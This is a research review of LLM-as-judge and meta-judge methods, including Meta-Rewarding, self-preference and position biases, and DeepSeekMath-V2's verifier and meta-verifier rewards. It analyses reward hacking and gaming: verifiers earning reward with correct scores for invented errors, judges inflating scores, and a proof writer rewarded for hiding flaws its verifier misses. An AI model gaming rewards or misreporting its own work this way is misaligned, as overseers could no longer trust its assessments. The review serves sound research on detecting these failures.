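GPT-4 grades both benchmarks, and in AlpacaEval 2 it also supplies the opponent's answers. A higher win rate therefore means that GPT-4 prefers the model's answers more often. People may well agree, since both benchmarks track human votes fairly closely across models. GPT-4 also had no part in the training loop, so the model could not simply learn GPT-4's preferences from its labels. But the *PRIMEAPE* comparison found that AI judges from different developers agree with each other more than with people, so a loop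 that rewards what one language model prefers may raise scores from another because the two share preferences.

### Did the judging improve?

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways, and the results are much less impressive than the win rates. In the test on fixed pairs, the original Llama model wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4 chose between them. The test used the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. After four rounds, the Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of them, compared with 53.0% for the older loop and 56.0% for the original model. The net gain over the original model is two or three pairs, which could easily be chance.

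In the test on self-chosen pairs, the judge ranks seven answers and GPT-4 checks whether the top one beats the bottom one. After two rounds, the judge trained on judgments agreed with GPT-4 72.3% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 60.0% for the older loop. By the fourth round the gap had narrowed to 79.3% against 78.4%, even though the older loop never trained on judgments. Each judge also gets different pairs in this test, so a judge can score well by picking answers that are very far apart in quality.

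Only the last test uses human labels, on 580 answers to 190 prompts. Agreement with them fell to 57.7% after one round, rose to 66.6% after two and was 63.0% after four, almost exactly where it began. The older loop was at 64.1% after two rounds, so the training on judgments may have helped for a while. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's own answers, on which it trained, and the human-written answers in the test. It is also possible that two further rounds of training on answers alone weakened what the model had learned about judging, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

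None of these tests measures self-preference, because the judge never has to choose between its own answer and someone else's, the only situation in which favouritism could show. In the two GPT-4 tests, all the answers come from the same Llama model, and in the human test none of them come from the judge. In training, too, every pair of judgments concerns one of the model's own answers, so the model gets no practice scoring anyone else's. Wu and colleagues note that the judge improved little on answers it had not written.

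### Known scores, votes and the model's own opinion

Silva and colleagues describe research on meta-judging as sparse. They discuss Meta-Rewarding alongside Self-Rationalizing Evaluators, a method from later in 2024. Both methods train a model on pairs of its own judgments, but Self-Rationalizing Evaluators aims to improve the model only as a judge, not as an actor. Its developers also compared several ways of deciding which judgment is better.

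They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to score single answers and one to compare two, and merged their weights into one judge. This judge wrote ten judgments of each example, always giving its reasons before its score. The researchers then formed preference pairs and applied DPO, using 5,000 examples in the first round and 500 in the second. They tried these rules for choosing between judgments:

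- **Known score.** The chosen judgment gives the score recorded in the training data, and the rejected one gives a different score. In the best version, the two scores are at least two points apart on the five-point scale.
- **Meta-judge.** The model rates its own judgments from one to five for the accuracy of the score and the quality of the reasoning.
- **Majority vote.** The most common score among the ten judgments counts as correct.

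RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. BiGGen Bench compares its scores with human ones.

| Rule | RewardBench | Correlation with human scores, BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge, before DPO | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Known score | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Majority vote | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Meta-judge | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Using the model's opinion of its own judgments did not improve the results. A variant that used a separate rating of the explanations to choose between judgments reached 0.71 on RewardBench, still slightly below a simple vote. When the researchers looked into why, they found that the model tended to prefer whichever judgment gave the higher score.

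This doesn't refute Meta-Rewarding, whose meta-judge compares judgments side by side, in both orders, while this one rated them one at a time. This model was also fine-tuned so heavily for scoring answers that it may have lost some of its ability to assess anything else. Majority voting still makes any meta-judge harder to justify, because it needs no labels or extra comparisons, only a count of scores the model has already produced.

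Using known scores worked best, but those scores reflect the views of whoever supplied them. Over both rounds, the judge's correlation with GPT-4's scores on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.65, and its correlation with human scores rose from 0.49 to 0.52. On a test from the same source as the training data, its correlation with GPT-4's scores rose from 0.86 to 0.93. Human annotators preferred the final judge's explanations to the starting judge's in 55% of cases, a modest improvement.

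### What later work has done with the idea

Some later researchers use a meta-judge to check verdicts but not for training. Silva and colleagues report that filtering judgments through a meta-judge made up of several models raised the precision of the accepted ones by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test with known answers. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, adds a meta-judge because its first judge sometimes overlooked invented facts. The meta-judge lowered the score in 50 of 1,500 conversations with GPT-5.1. The researchers read those 50 and found real errors that the first judge had missed, mostly invented facts. They take the low number as a sign that the first judge is reliable, but it could also mean that both judges miss the same errors. Reading only the flagged conversations can't rule that out.

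Recent work on training judges has mostly replaced the meta-judge's opinion with other training signals. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns every prompt into a judging task with a verdict that can be checked, and rewards the judge for reaching it. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies a similar idea to judges that read both images and text. The model produces answers of deliberately different quality, judges them, and trains only on the judgments that match the intended order. This raised the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on VL-RewardBench from 0.38 to 0.51.

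Other projects also score the judge's reasoning but base the score on outside evidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to score critiques, using human critiques as the reference. Updating that model as the judge changed worked slightly better than leaving it fixed (0.636 against 0.627 on one Llama model), but using its score as the only reward gave unstable results on some models. In *DUAL RM* (2026), the reward depends on whether an answer improves when the judge revises it using its own criteria. A second reward model measures the improvement, so that model's preferences affect the reward instead of the meta-judge's.

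*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training the judge helps the actor. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. When the Judge was trained too, the Solver improved for all ten rounds. With a frozen Judge, it kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, as Wu and colleagues had predicted would happen if the judge did not improve. On tasks with checkable answers, the Solver finished at 54.4 with the trained Judge, compared with 52.7 with the frozen one. On open-ended tasks, the scores were 20.8 and 16.4.

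Chu and colleagues wanted training labels that did not depend on the Judge's own scores, since those could reinforce its biases. They used pairs in which one answer should be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other kind, an answer the models assemble from solved subtasks counts as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

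Claude Opus 4.8 checked these labels and often disagreed. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, though this rose to 70 to 80% in later rounds. For the pairs of Solver and Challenger, its agreement with the labels fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became harder. If Opus's judgments were correct, about a third of those later labels trained the Judge to prefer a worse answer because it came from the Solver. This comes close to training for favouritism, since half of the scheme labels answers by who wrote them, even though none of the labels depend on the Judge's own assessment any more.

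## What biases does the meta-judge bring in?

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues also examined the meta-judge by recording how often the winning judgment in a pair had given the higher score and how often it was presented first. One round of training changed both rates considerably.

| | Before the loop | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment with the higher score wins | 63.0% | 97.7% |
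| First judgment wins, scores differ | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| First judgment wins, scores equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| First judgment wins, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |

Preferring the higher score is sometimes correct. If a judge is too strict, the more generous of its two judgments will often be more accurate, which could partly explain a rate of 63%. A rate of 97.7% is much harder to justify, because the stricter judgment would have to be wrong almost every time.

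Position bias is strongest where the scores were equal and the meta-judge had only the explanations to go by. In these pairs, the judgment shown first won 87.8% of the time. Because the meta-judge sees every pair in both orders, this means that, leaving ties aside, whichever judgment came first won both times in at least three quarters of them. The correction for position stops such a pair from favouring either judgment, but it can't show which one was better.

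### From a preference to training data

The preference for high scores feeds back into the model in five steps:

1. The judge writes 11 judgments of one answer, which the loop has picked because its scores vary a lot.
2. The meta-judge favours the judgments with higher scores, so these get higher ratings.
3. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair, usually with a generous judgment as the chosen one and a strict judgment as the rejected one.
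4. DPO makes the model more likely to write generous judgments.
5. The same model is the meta-judge in the next round, now with a stronger preference for high scores.

Even a mild preference for higher scores has a large effect, because the loop keeps only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked judgments. Suppose six of the 11 judgments give an answer five points and the other five give it four. Each judgment takes part in 20 comparisons. If the higher score wins 63% of the time and equal scores split evenly, a five-point judgment wins 11.3 comparisons on average and a four-point judgment wins 8.4. The top-ranked judgment will usually be a five and the bottom-ranked one a four. Since the loop also selects answers that the judge scores inconsistently, the model learns to give the higher score in those cases.

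The last step is less obvious, because no training pair teaches the model how to compare judgments. Familiarity may explain it, since DPO makes the wording of generous judgments more probable, and Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured predictable text more than people did. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

After two rounds, the judge's mean score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five. This can harm the actor's training because scores are capped at five, so high scores can't all rise by the same amount and preserve the ranking of the answers. If the judge becomes 0.6 points more generous, two answers that averaged 4.2 and 4.8 end up at 4.8 and 5.0, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. Two answers that both started above 4.4 would tie. The judge's use of scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9 partly offset this, although its instructions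 asked for whole points.

Wu and colleagues report the judge's agreement with GPT-4 both with ties counted as half and with ties left out, so we can calculate how often the judge tied. On the fixed pairs, it gave both answers the same average score about 10% of the time after one round and 23% after two. The older loop, which never trained on judgments, also tied on 22% of the pairs after two rounds. By the fourth round its ties had fallen to 5%, while Meta-Rewarding's were still at 22%. So training on judgments can't be the only cause of ties, but it may have kept the tie rate from falling.

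These biases help explain why the researchers stopped training on judgments after two rounds. In a third round, the meta-judge would have preferred the higher score in nearly every comparison where the scores differed, and position would have decided most of the other comparisons. Training on these pairs would have taught the judge little except to give high scores. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between answers. Despite the compressed scale, the actor's win rate kept rising in the two rounds that followed. With 11 scores to average, the judge could evidently still separate many good answers from bad ones.

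### Every text has the same author

Self-preference is harder to find in this loop than a preference for high scores. The reasoning below is based on the loop's design, and Wu and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of three parts: the answer's quality q, a bonus b if the judge wrote the answer, and c × f, where f is how familiar the wording is and c is how much the judge likes familiar wording. In the loop, both answers in a pair come from the model, so the difference between their scores is

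(q₁ − q₂) + c(f₁ − f₂).

Any bonus the judge gives the model's own answers cancels out, as it did in the original self-rewarding loop. Apart from the effect of the score ceiling of five, a judge that adds two points to every answer would produce the same training pairs as one that adds none. DPO therefore can't penalise the bonus, and a researcher couldn't find it even by reading every pair. The meta-judge compares two judgments that the model wrote about its own answer, so any general bonus for its own judgments cancels out too.

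The preference for familiar wording does not cancel, so the loop can push the model towards its most typical writing. The gap in familiarity between the model's own text and everyone else's may then widen. When the trained judge later compares its own answer with another author's, the difference in score is

(q_own − q_other) + b + c(f_own − f_other),

and the last term may have grown. Self-preference could therefore increase even though no training pair ever compared two authors. If Wataoka and colleagues are right that familiarity causes most self-preference, b is small to begin with and most of the bias is in the term that the loop can strengthen.

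Training could also reduce self-preference, either by teaching the judge to give quality more weight or by changing its writing so much that its older answers become less familiar. The design shows only that nothing in the loop directly counteracts self-preference.

The published tests don't show whether the rise in scores reflects a self-preference. The model learned to score generously by judging its own answers. If it became equally generous to everyone, its choices between authors would hardly change, but if it became generous only to text like its own, it acquired a self-preference. The judge ended up little better at ranking human-written answers than it began, but that test didn't measure whether its scores for them rose as much as its scores for its own. Researchers could check this by having the first and last judges score the same mixed set of answers.

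*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) supports part of the argument with an experiment on tasks with known answers. It studies reinforcement learning in which the model supplies its own reward, and varies how closely that reward follows the model's confidence. A closer link helped training when the model's favoured answer was right, but strengthened updates in the wrong direction when it was wrong. Rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than withholding reward from right ones, which is a reason to worry about a judge whose scores drift upwards. However, confidence in an answer differs from familiarity with a style, and the study concerns correctness, not partiality towards an author.

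Using an outside judge would avoid having the model judge itself, but the outside judge can bring its own biases. Wu and colleagues tried choosing the answer pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model. After one round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself and 25.5% before the loop began. They suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

### Meta-judges outside training

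A meta-judge can also review verdicts when no model is being trained, and several models can share the work. Silva and colleagues call bias in meta-judging an open question and cite *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as one of the first systematic studies of it.

Ma and colleagues gave a meta-judge two to four judgments of the same pair of answers, each written by a different model. In one mode, the meta-judge selected the best judgment. In the other, it read them all and wrote its own. The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They did this for four biases:

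- **Position:** they swapped the order of the answers.
- **Verbosity:** they made one answer longer without making it much better.
- **Bandwagon:** they added a claim that most people preferred one of the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** they asked the judges to work through the task before reading the answers.

On average, the meta-judge's verdicts were 1.4 percentage points less consistent than those of a single judge. Consistency fell by 2.6 points on the bandwagon test, 2.0 on chain of thought and 1.1 on verbosity, but did not change significantly on position. Most of the loss came from pools of two judgments, while larger pools did about as well as a single judge. Given four judgments, a meta-judge that wrote its own verdict was slightly more consistent on position than a single judge. Having two models debate the verdict lowered consistency much more, by about eight points after the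 first exchange, perhaps partly because the researchers encouraged the second model to disagree.

These results suggest that adding a meta-judge does little harm, but they don't show that it corrects much. Consistency is also different from accuracy, since a judge can pick the same wrong answer every time, and one that changes its answer after further reasoning may have corrected a mistake.

Ma and colleagues also added a judge that they had modified, using a method called PINE, to ignore the order of the answers. Meta-judges chose this judge's verdicts less often than they would have by picking at random, although they should have chosen them often if they could recognise an unbiased judgment. The researchers suspect that meta-judges prefer judgments with compelling explanations. However, the modified judge was Qwen1.5-32B, an older model than the others, and its judgments may simply have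 been worse.

The study did not test for self-preference. Some pools included the meta-judge's own judgment, without its author's name, but the researchers report selection rates only for the PINE judge. In the smallest pools, the meta-judge had to choose between the PINE judgment and its own, and it chose its own more often. Self-preference could explain this, but so could bad judging by the older model.

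*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) used meta-judges to filter another model's judgments. GPT-4o-mini judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the correct verdict is known. Meta-judges then scored each judgment on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logical soundness, and the researchers kept those that scored above 4.5 out of five. The gain of more than 15 points that Silva and colleagues report comes from this study.

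| Judge | Filter | Share of kept verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, simple rubric | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini and Claude discuss | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini and Claude vote | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, simple rubric | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 67.8% |

Voting did best, but with only two models, a majority required both to approve. A stricter filter can raise the share of correct verdicts by discarding many good ones along with the bad, so the gain depends partly on how many verdicts one is willing to lose. Discussion did worse than voting, and Li and colleagues think this is because the models' opinions converge during discussion. The limit of self-checking is clearest with Llama, whose verdicts were barely better than chance and hardly improved after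 its own review.

Li and colleagues did not test self-preference either, but their results give a hint. GPT-4o-mini did not approve all its own judgments, because filtering them would then not have raised their accuracy. With the short version of the rubric, it filtered them slightly better (68.7%) than GPT-4o (65.7%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.5%) or Llama 3.1 405B (64.5%) did. It could still have been somewhat too lenient, particularly in mathematics, where its review with the simple rubric lowered the share of correct verdicts from 78.6% to 71.4%. To find out, the researchers would have to compare how often each model approves its own wrong verdicts with how often it approves those of the other models.

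### A judge that reviews its own verdict

The most recent study, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models and a single reviewer. A judge gives a verdict, checks it for a named bias, and then decides again. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases. Four were familiar, such as position and verbosity. For the other three, the researchers added fabricated citations, a confident tone or professional formatting to wrong answers.

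The review improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. The largest gain was on verbosity, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Much of the benefit can depend on naming the bias in the prompt. Opus's accuracy on verbosity rose by 4.6 points when the prompt named the bias, but by 0.8 points when it referred only to "any systematic bias". The general prompt worked as well as the specific one for position and for positive or negative tone.

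Fabricated citations were the hardest case. Opus initially got 106 of the 500 comparisons with fabricated citations wrong, and its review corrected only 28. The review usually identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warning Opus about the bias before it gave a verdict fixed 62 of the 106. A judge may therefore be better at avoiding a bias when warned than at identifying it in its own verdict afterwards, although this pattern did not hold for every bias.

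Self-preference was not one of the seven biases, but Yin and colleagues checked whether Opus defended verdicts because they were its own. They changed only one description in the review prompt, which presented the verdict as either "the model's own judgment" or that of a different external model. Final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points. Two of the paper's results for the ordinary review differ by the same amount on position bias, so this could easily be noise. For fabricated citations, where Opus had the most errors to defend, it was more accurate with the "own" label, by two cases in 500.

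This is good evidence that the label made little difference to Opus. It is weaker evidence about self-preference in general, because the verdict under review always came from Opus, regardless of the label. The reviewer saw which answer the judge had chosen but not the judge's reasoning, so it had no familiar writing to recognise or prefer. A meta-judge in a training loop, however, reads the whole explanation.

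### Do models favour their own judgments?

A direct test would have several models judge the same answers, then have each model rank all the judgments without seeing who wrote them. If the correct verdicts were known, the test would show whether a model favours its own wrong judgments over equally wrong ones from other models. None of the meta-judging studies above did this. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites two earlier studies as showing that models rate their own judgments above other models', but objects that this preference could be for a style rather than for oneself.

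Some evidence comes from feedback, which, like a judgment, assesses someone else's work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, asked OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants to comment on 90 students' explanations of short programs. Three researchers and the model then scored the comments. The model rated its own comments higher than the researchers did. The researchers also preferred the model's comments to the assistants' on average, so the model's high scores for its own comments were partly deserved. Because no other model wrote comments, the excess could reflect a preference for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found such a general preference in a reanalysis of earlier data, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

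Other studies vary the stated source of a judgment. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a moral position they had not originally preferred and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. The models adopted the position far more often when it appeared to be their own past judgment. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones, which fits the small differences Yin and colleagues found with Opus 4.6.

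In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judging an answer immediately after writing it passed it about as often as when they acted as an external judge and could read the reasoning behind it. Hiding the reasoning changed the pass rate much more. This suggests that reading an explanation makes a judge more likely to accept an answer, whoever wrote the explanation. A meta-judge is exposed to the same effect because it reads mostly explanations.

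## Does it help if experts or known answers train the top checker?

Meta-Rewarding didn't show the model what a good judgment looked like, and after one round its meta-judge chose the higher score almost every time. By contrast, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used grades from mathematicians to train both a verifier that checks a model's mathematical proofs and a meta-verifier that checks the verifier.

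Comparing final answers doesn't work for proofs, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no numerical answer. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is valid, so they can grade the steps instead.

### The right score for the wrong reason

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier using GRPO with the reward

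R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's score, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on which errors the verifier describes. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier earns the full reward if it also scores the proof 0, even if its reason is an imaginary mistake in the algebra. An author who relied on that analysis would rewrite the algebra and leave the faulty division unchanged.

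Later work found that models often reach the right verdict without finding the real problem. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 proofs written by language models. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an analysis consistent with the experts' notes for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

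### Training the meta-verifier

DeepSeek's remedy had four steps:

1. Train a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Have mathematicians grade its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported errors exist and justify the score.
3. Train a meta-verifier to predict these grades, using the same kind of reward.
4. Continue training the verifier with the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta, as an extra factor: R_format × R_score × R_meta.

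Because the terms are multiplied, an accurate score can't offset invented errors. In the example, inventing the algebra mistake now earns 1 × 0 = 0.

The meta-verifier gives 0 if all the errors the verifier reports are invented, and 0.5 if only some are or if the score doesn't fit the errors. If the verifier reports no errors, the meta-verifier must accept that under its instructions, even when the proof contains obvious ones. It therefore catches invented errors but not missed ones, which only the expert's score can penalise.

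That penalty is sometimes mild. A verifier that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect gets no reward, because its score is off by a full point. If the proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that calls it perfect still gets a reward of 0.5. So does a verifier that scores this proof correctly but names one real error and one invented one.

Shao and colleagues split the work this way because they consider it easier to check a reported error than to find one.

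With the extra factor, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so some of the rise may mean only that the verifier learned which criticisms the meta-verifier accepts. The verifier probably did not earn higher grades just by reporting fewer errors, because it would then have given too many proofs high scores and become less accurate. Expert grades for analyses from before and after this training would have been a better test, but Shao and colleagues did not publish any.

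In a cleaner comparison, Kong and colleagues gave a meta-verifier an expert's notes on each proof and had it check whether the verifier's analysis matched them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with no special training, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time in this role. When it checked proofs without notes, it caught only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Its reliability as a meta-verifier therefore comes mainly from the notes.

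They then trained the same verifier in two ways and tested both versions on 94 held-out proofs. When the reward covered only the verdict, the verifier caught 67.3% of the invalid proofs. When it also covered the reasons, the verifier caught 72.1% and accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The gain is fewer than five proofs, so its size is uncertain.

Other changes helped more. The researchers added expert annotations of difficult proofs, added repaired proofs as examples of valid ones, and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. Together, these changes raised the combined score for valid and invalid proofs from 69.0 to 82.1.

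### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek next trained the proof writer, using the verifier's score as its reward. When the writer produced a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. It could improve a proof in response to outside criticism, but it assessed its own work less strictly than the verifier did. This resembles self-preference, although Shao and colleagues did not test whether the writer was equally lenient towards other models' proofs.

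They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, also written s. The writer's score for its own proof is s′, and R_meta now grades the writer's account of its own errors. For outputs in the required form, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total |
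|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Fatally flawed, with real errors named | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Minor errors, all real | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Fatally flawed | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

The writer gets a reward of 0 if it calls a flawed proof correct and 0.24 if it honestly marks the proof as flawed. A correct proof gets at least 0.76 whatever the self-assessment, and 1 if the self-assessment is also correct, so admitting failure never scores higher than succeeding. Honesty matters most on problems the model can't solve. If every attempt at a problem is fatally flawed, the rewards differ only because of the self-assessments, and GRPO makes the honest ones more likely.

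But the reward doesn't encourage the writer to express moderate doubt. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and the chance that it is correct is p. Calling it correct earns 0.24p on average from the self-assessment. Calling it flawed earns 0.24(1 − p) on average if the writer can name a real error. The writer therefore does best by calling the proof correct whenever p is above one half. If it could name the real error in only half of the flawed proofs, that threshold would fall to one third. A middle score of 0.5 never does better than both extremes, so a writer that is 60% sure earns the most on average by claiming full success.

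"Honest" here also means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that admits the error earns 0.76, while one that hides it earns 1. The extra reward makes the writer more likely to admit errors that the verifier can find, but discourages it from admitting the others.

To test the self-assessments, Shao and colleagues had the trained writer make 32 separate attempts at each problem from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it could revise its proof several times in each attempt. The proofs the writer scored highest were much better than the average proof, so the self-assessments were informative. But DeepSeek's own verifier judged these proofs, and the writer had been trained to predict that verifier's scores.

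### When automatic labels replace the experts

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and expert labels took more time. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced human annotation entirely:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports errors, the model runs several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
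3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis finds a legitimate error, the label is 1.
5. The procedure discards the remaining unclear cases, or sends them to an expert if one is available.

The verifier can learn from these labels because many attempts find more errors than one attempt does. If only three analyses out of 20 find a real error, the label still records it, and training then teaches the verifier to find such errors on the first attempt. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

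Such a rate would matter most for the proofs labelled 1. In the earlier rounds, expert scores were the only protection against missed errors, since the meta-verifier does not check for them. With automatic labels, an error that the verifier never detects produces a label of 1, and the verifier earns full reward for missing it again. Repeated checking helps if each attempt has some independent chance of finding the error. If a single analysis catches an error one time in ten, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model always accepts a certain kind of faulty argument, more attempts won't help.

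### How good were the proofs?

The competition results are the strongest evidence for the system because human experts graded them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

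The system used a lot of computation to reach that result. It began each problem with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own set of 91 problems. DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs from all three models, so family bias could have affected the result. None of the tests show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the researchers did not report results for a system trained without it.

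Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write and check proofs. They largely followed DeepSeek's reward for the writer, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. So a separate reward for honest self-assessment is not essential for writing good proofs, but the team did not test whether it would have helped.

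The official grades also exposed errors that the models had missed. Nvidia's verifiers estimated the total at about 32 points, as did an outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers consulted after the competition. Both estimates were about two points too high, entirely because of Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The error is small out of 42 points, but it shows that judges from four developers can overrate the same proofs.

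They also tested the verifiers on 300 proofs from a practice run, with the outside jury's scores as gold labels. One version of Nemotron wrongly accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs when all eight of its judgments had to agree. Adding eight judgments from a second, differently trained version cut this to 1.1%, because the second version rejected six of the eight bad proofs that the first had accepted. This strict rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. That does little harm during a search, which can keep revising a rejected proof, but it would make the rule a poor source of training labels.

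Among the 25 proofs that passed the strict rule, one deserved no credit. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron each graded it eight times and gave it full marks all 24 times. If a procedure like DeepSeek's had used these verifiers, it would have labelled the proof correct. The outside jury gave it 0, so judges from other developers can catch errors that one model family misses, even though they miss some of the same ones.

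### Known answers instead of expert grades

Expert grades are expensive, so other researchers train checkers on tasks where a program can check the answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen2.5 models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and GRPO rewarded the model when its verdict was right. Every training batch contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that approved every solution would get only half the available reward. The self-rewarding loop did not penalize general leniency in this way.

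The researchers also trained copies of the same models only to solve problems. They then tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judging and made the middle-sized model a worse judge. It improved the largest model's judging almost as much as training to judge did, so separate training for judging may help less as models grow. The models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. After training to judge, the 7B model averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training to solve, and its solutions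 were about a quarter as long.

This training directly penalises a model for approving its own wrong answers. But Chen and colleagues did not measure, before and after training, whether the models approved their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, so we don't know whether, or by how much, the training reduced partiality. The reward also depends only on the verdict, like DeepSeek's first reward, so a model can earn it without finding the actual mistake.

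A full solution contains more information than a final answer. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use it to teach a verifier where a solution goes wrong:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the attempt next to a reference solution and explains what is wrong.
3. Another copy, the student, reads only the attempt and writes its own feedback.
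4. Training moves the probabilities that the student assigns to each word towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

The student and the teacher start as the same model, so the reference solution is the only source of new information. After training, the verifier works without the reference solution.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on problems that it rarely solved, letting it revise its answers for up to 20 rounds. Its final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest questions in a science benchmark, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 2.1% with an untrained verifier and to 21.0% with the trained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising over the revisions even though the answers stopped improving. When both verifiers accepted the same share of answers, the trained verifier's approvals were three to five times as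 likely to be right.

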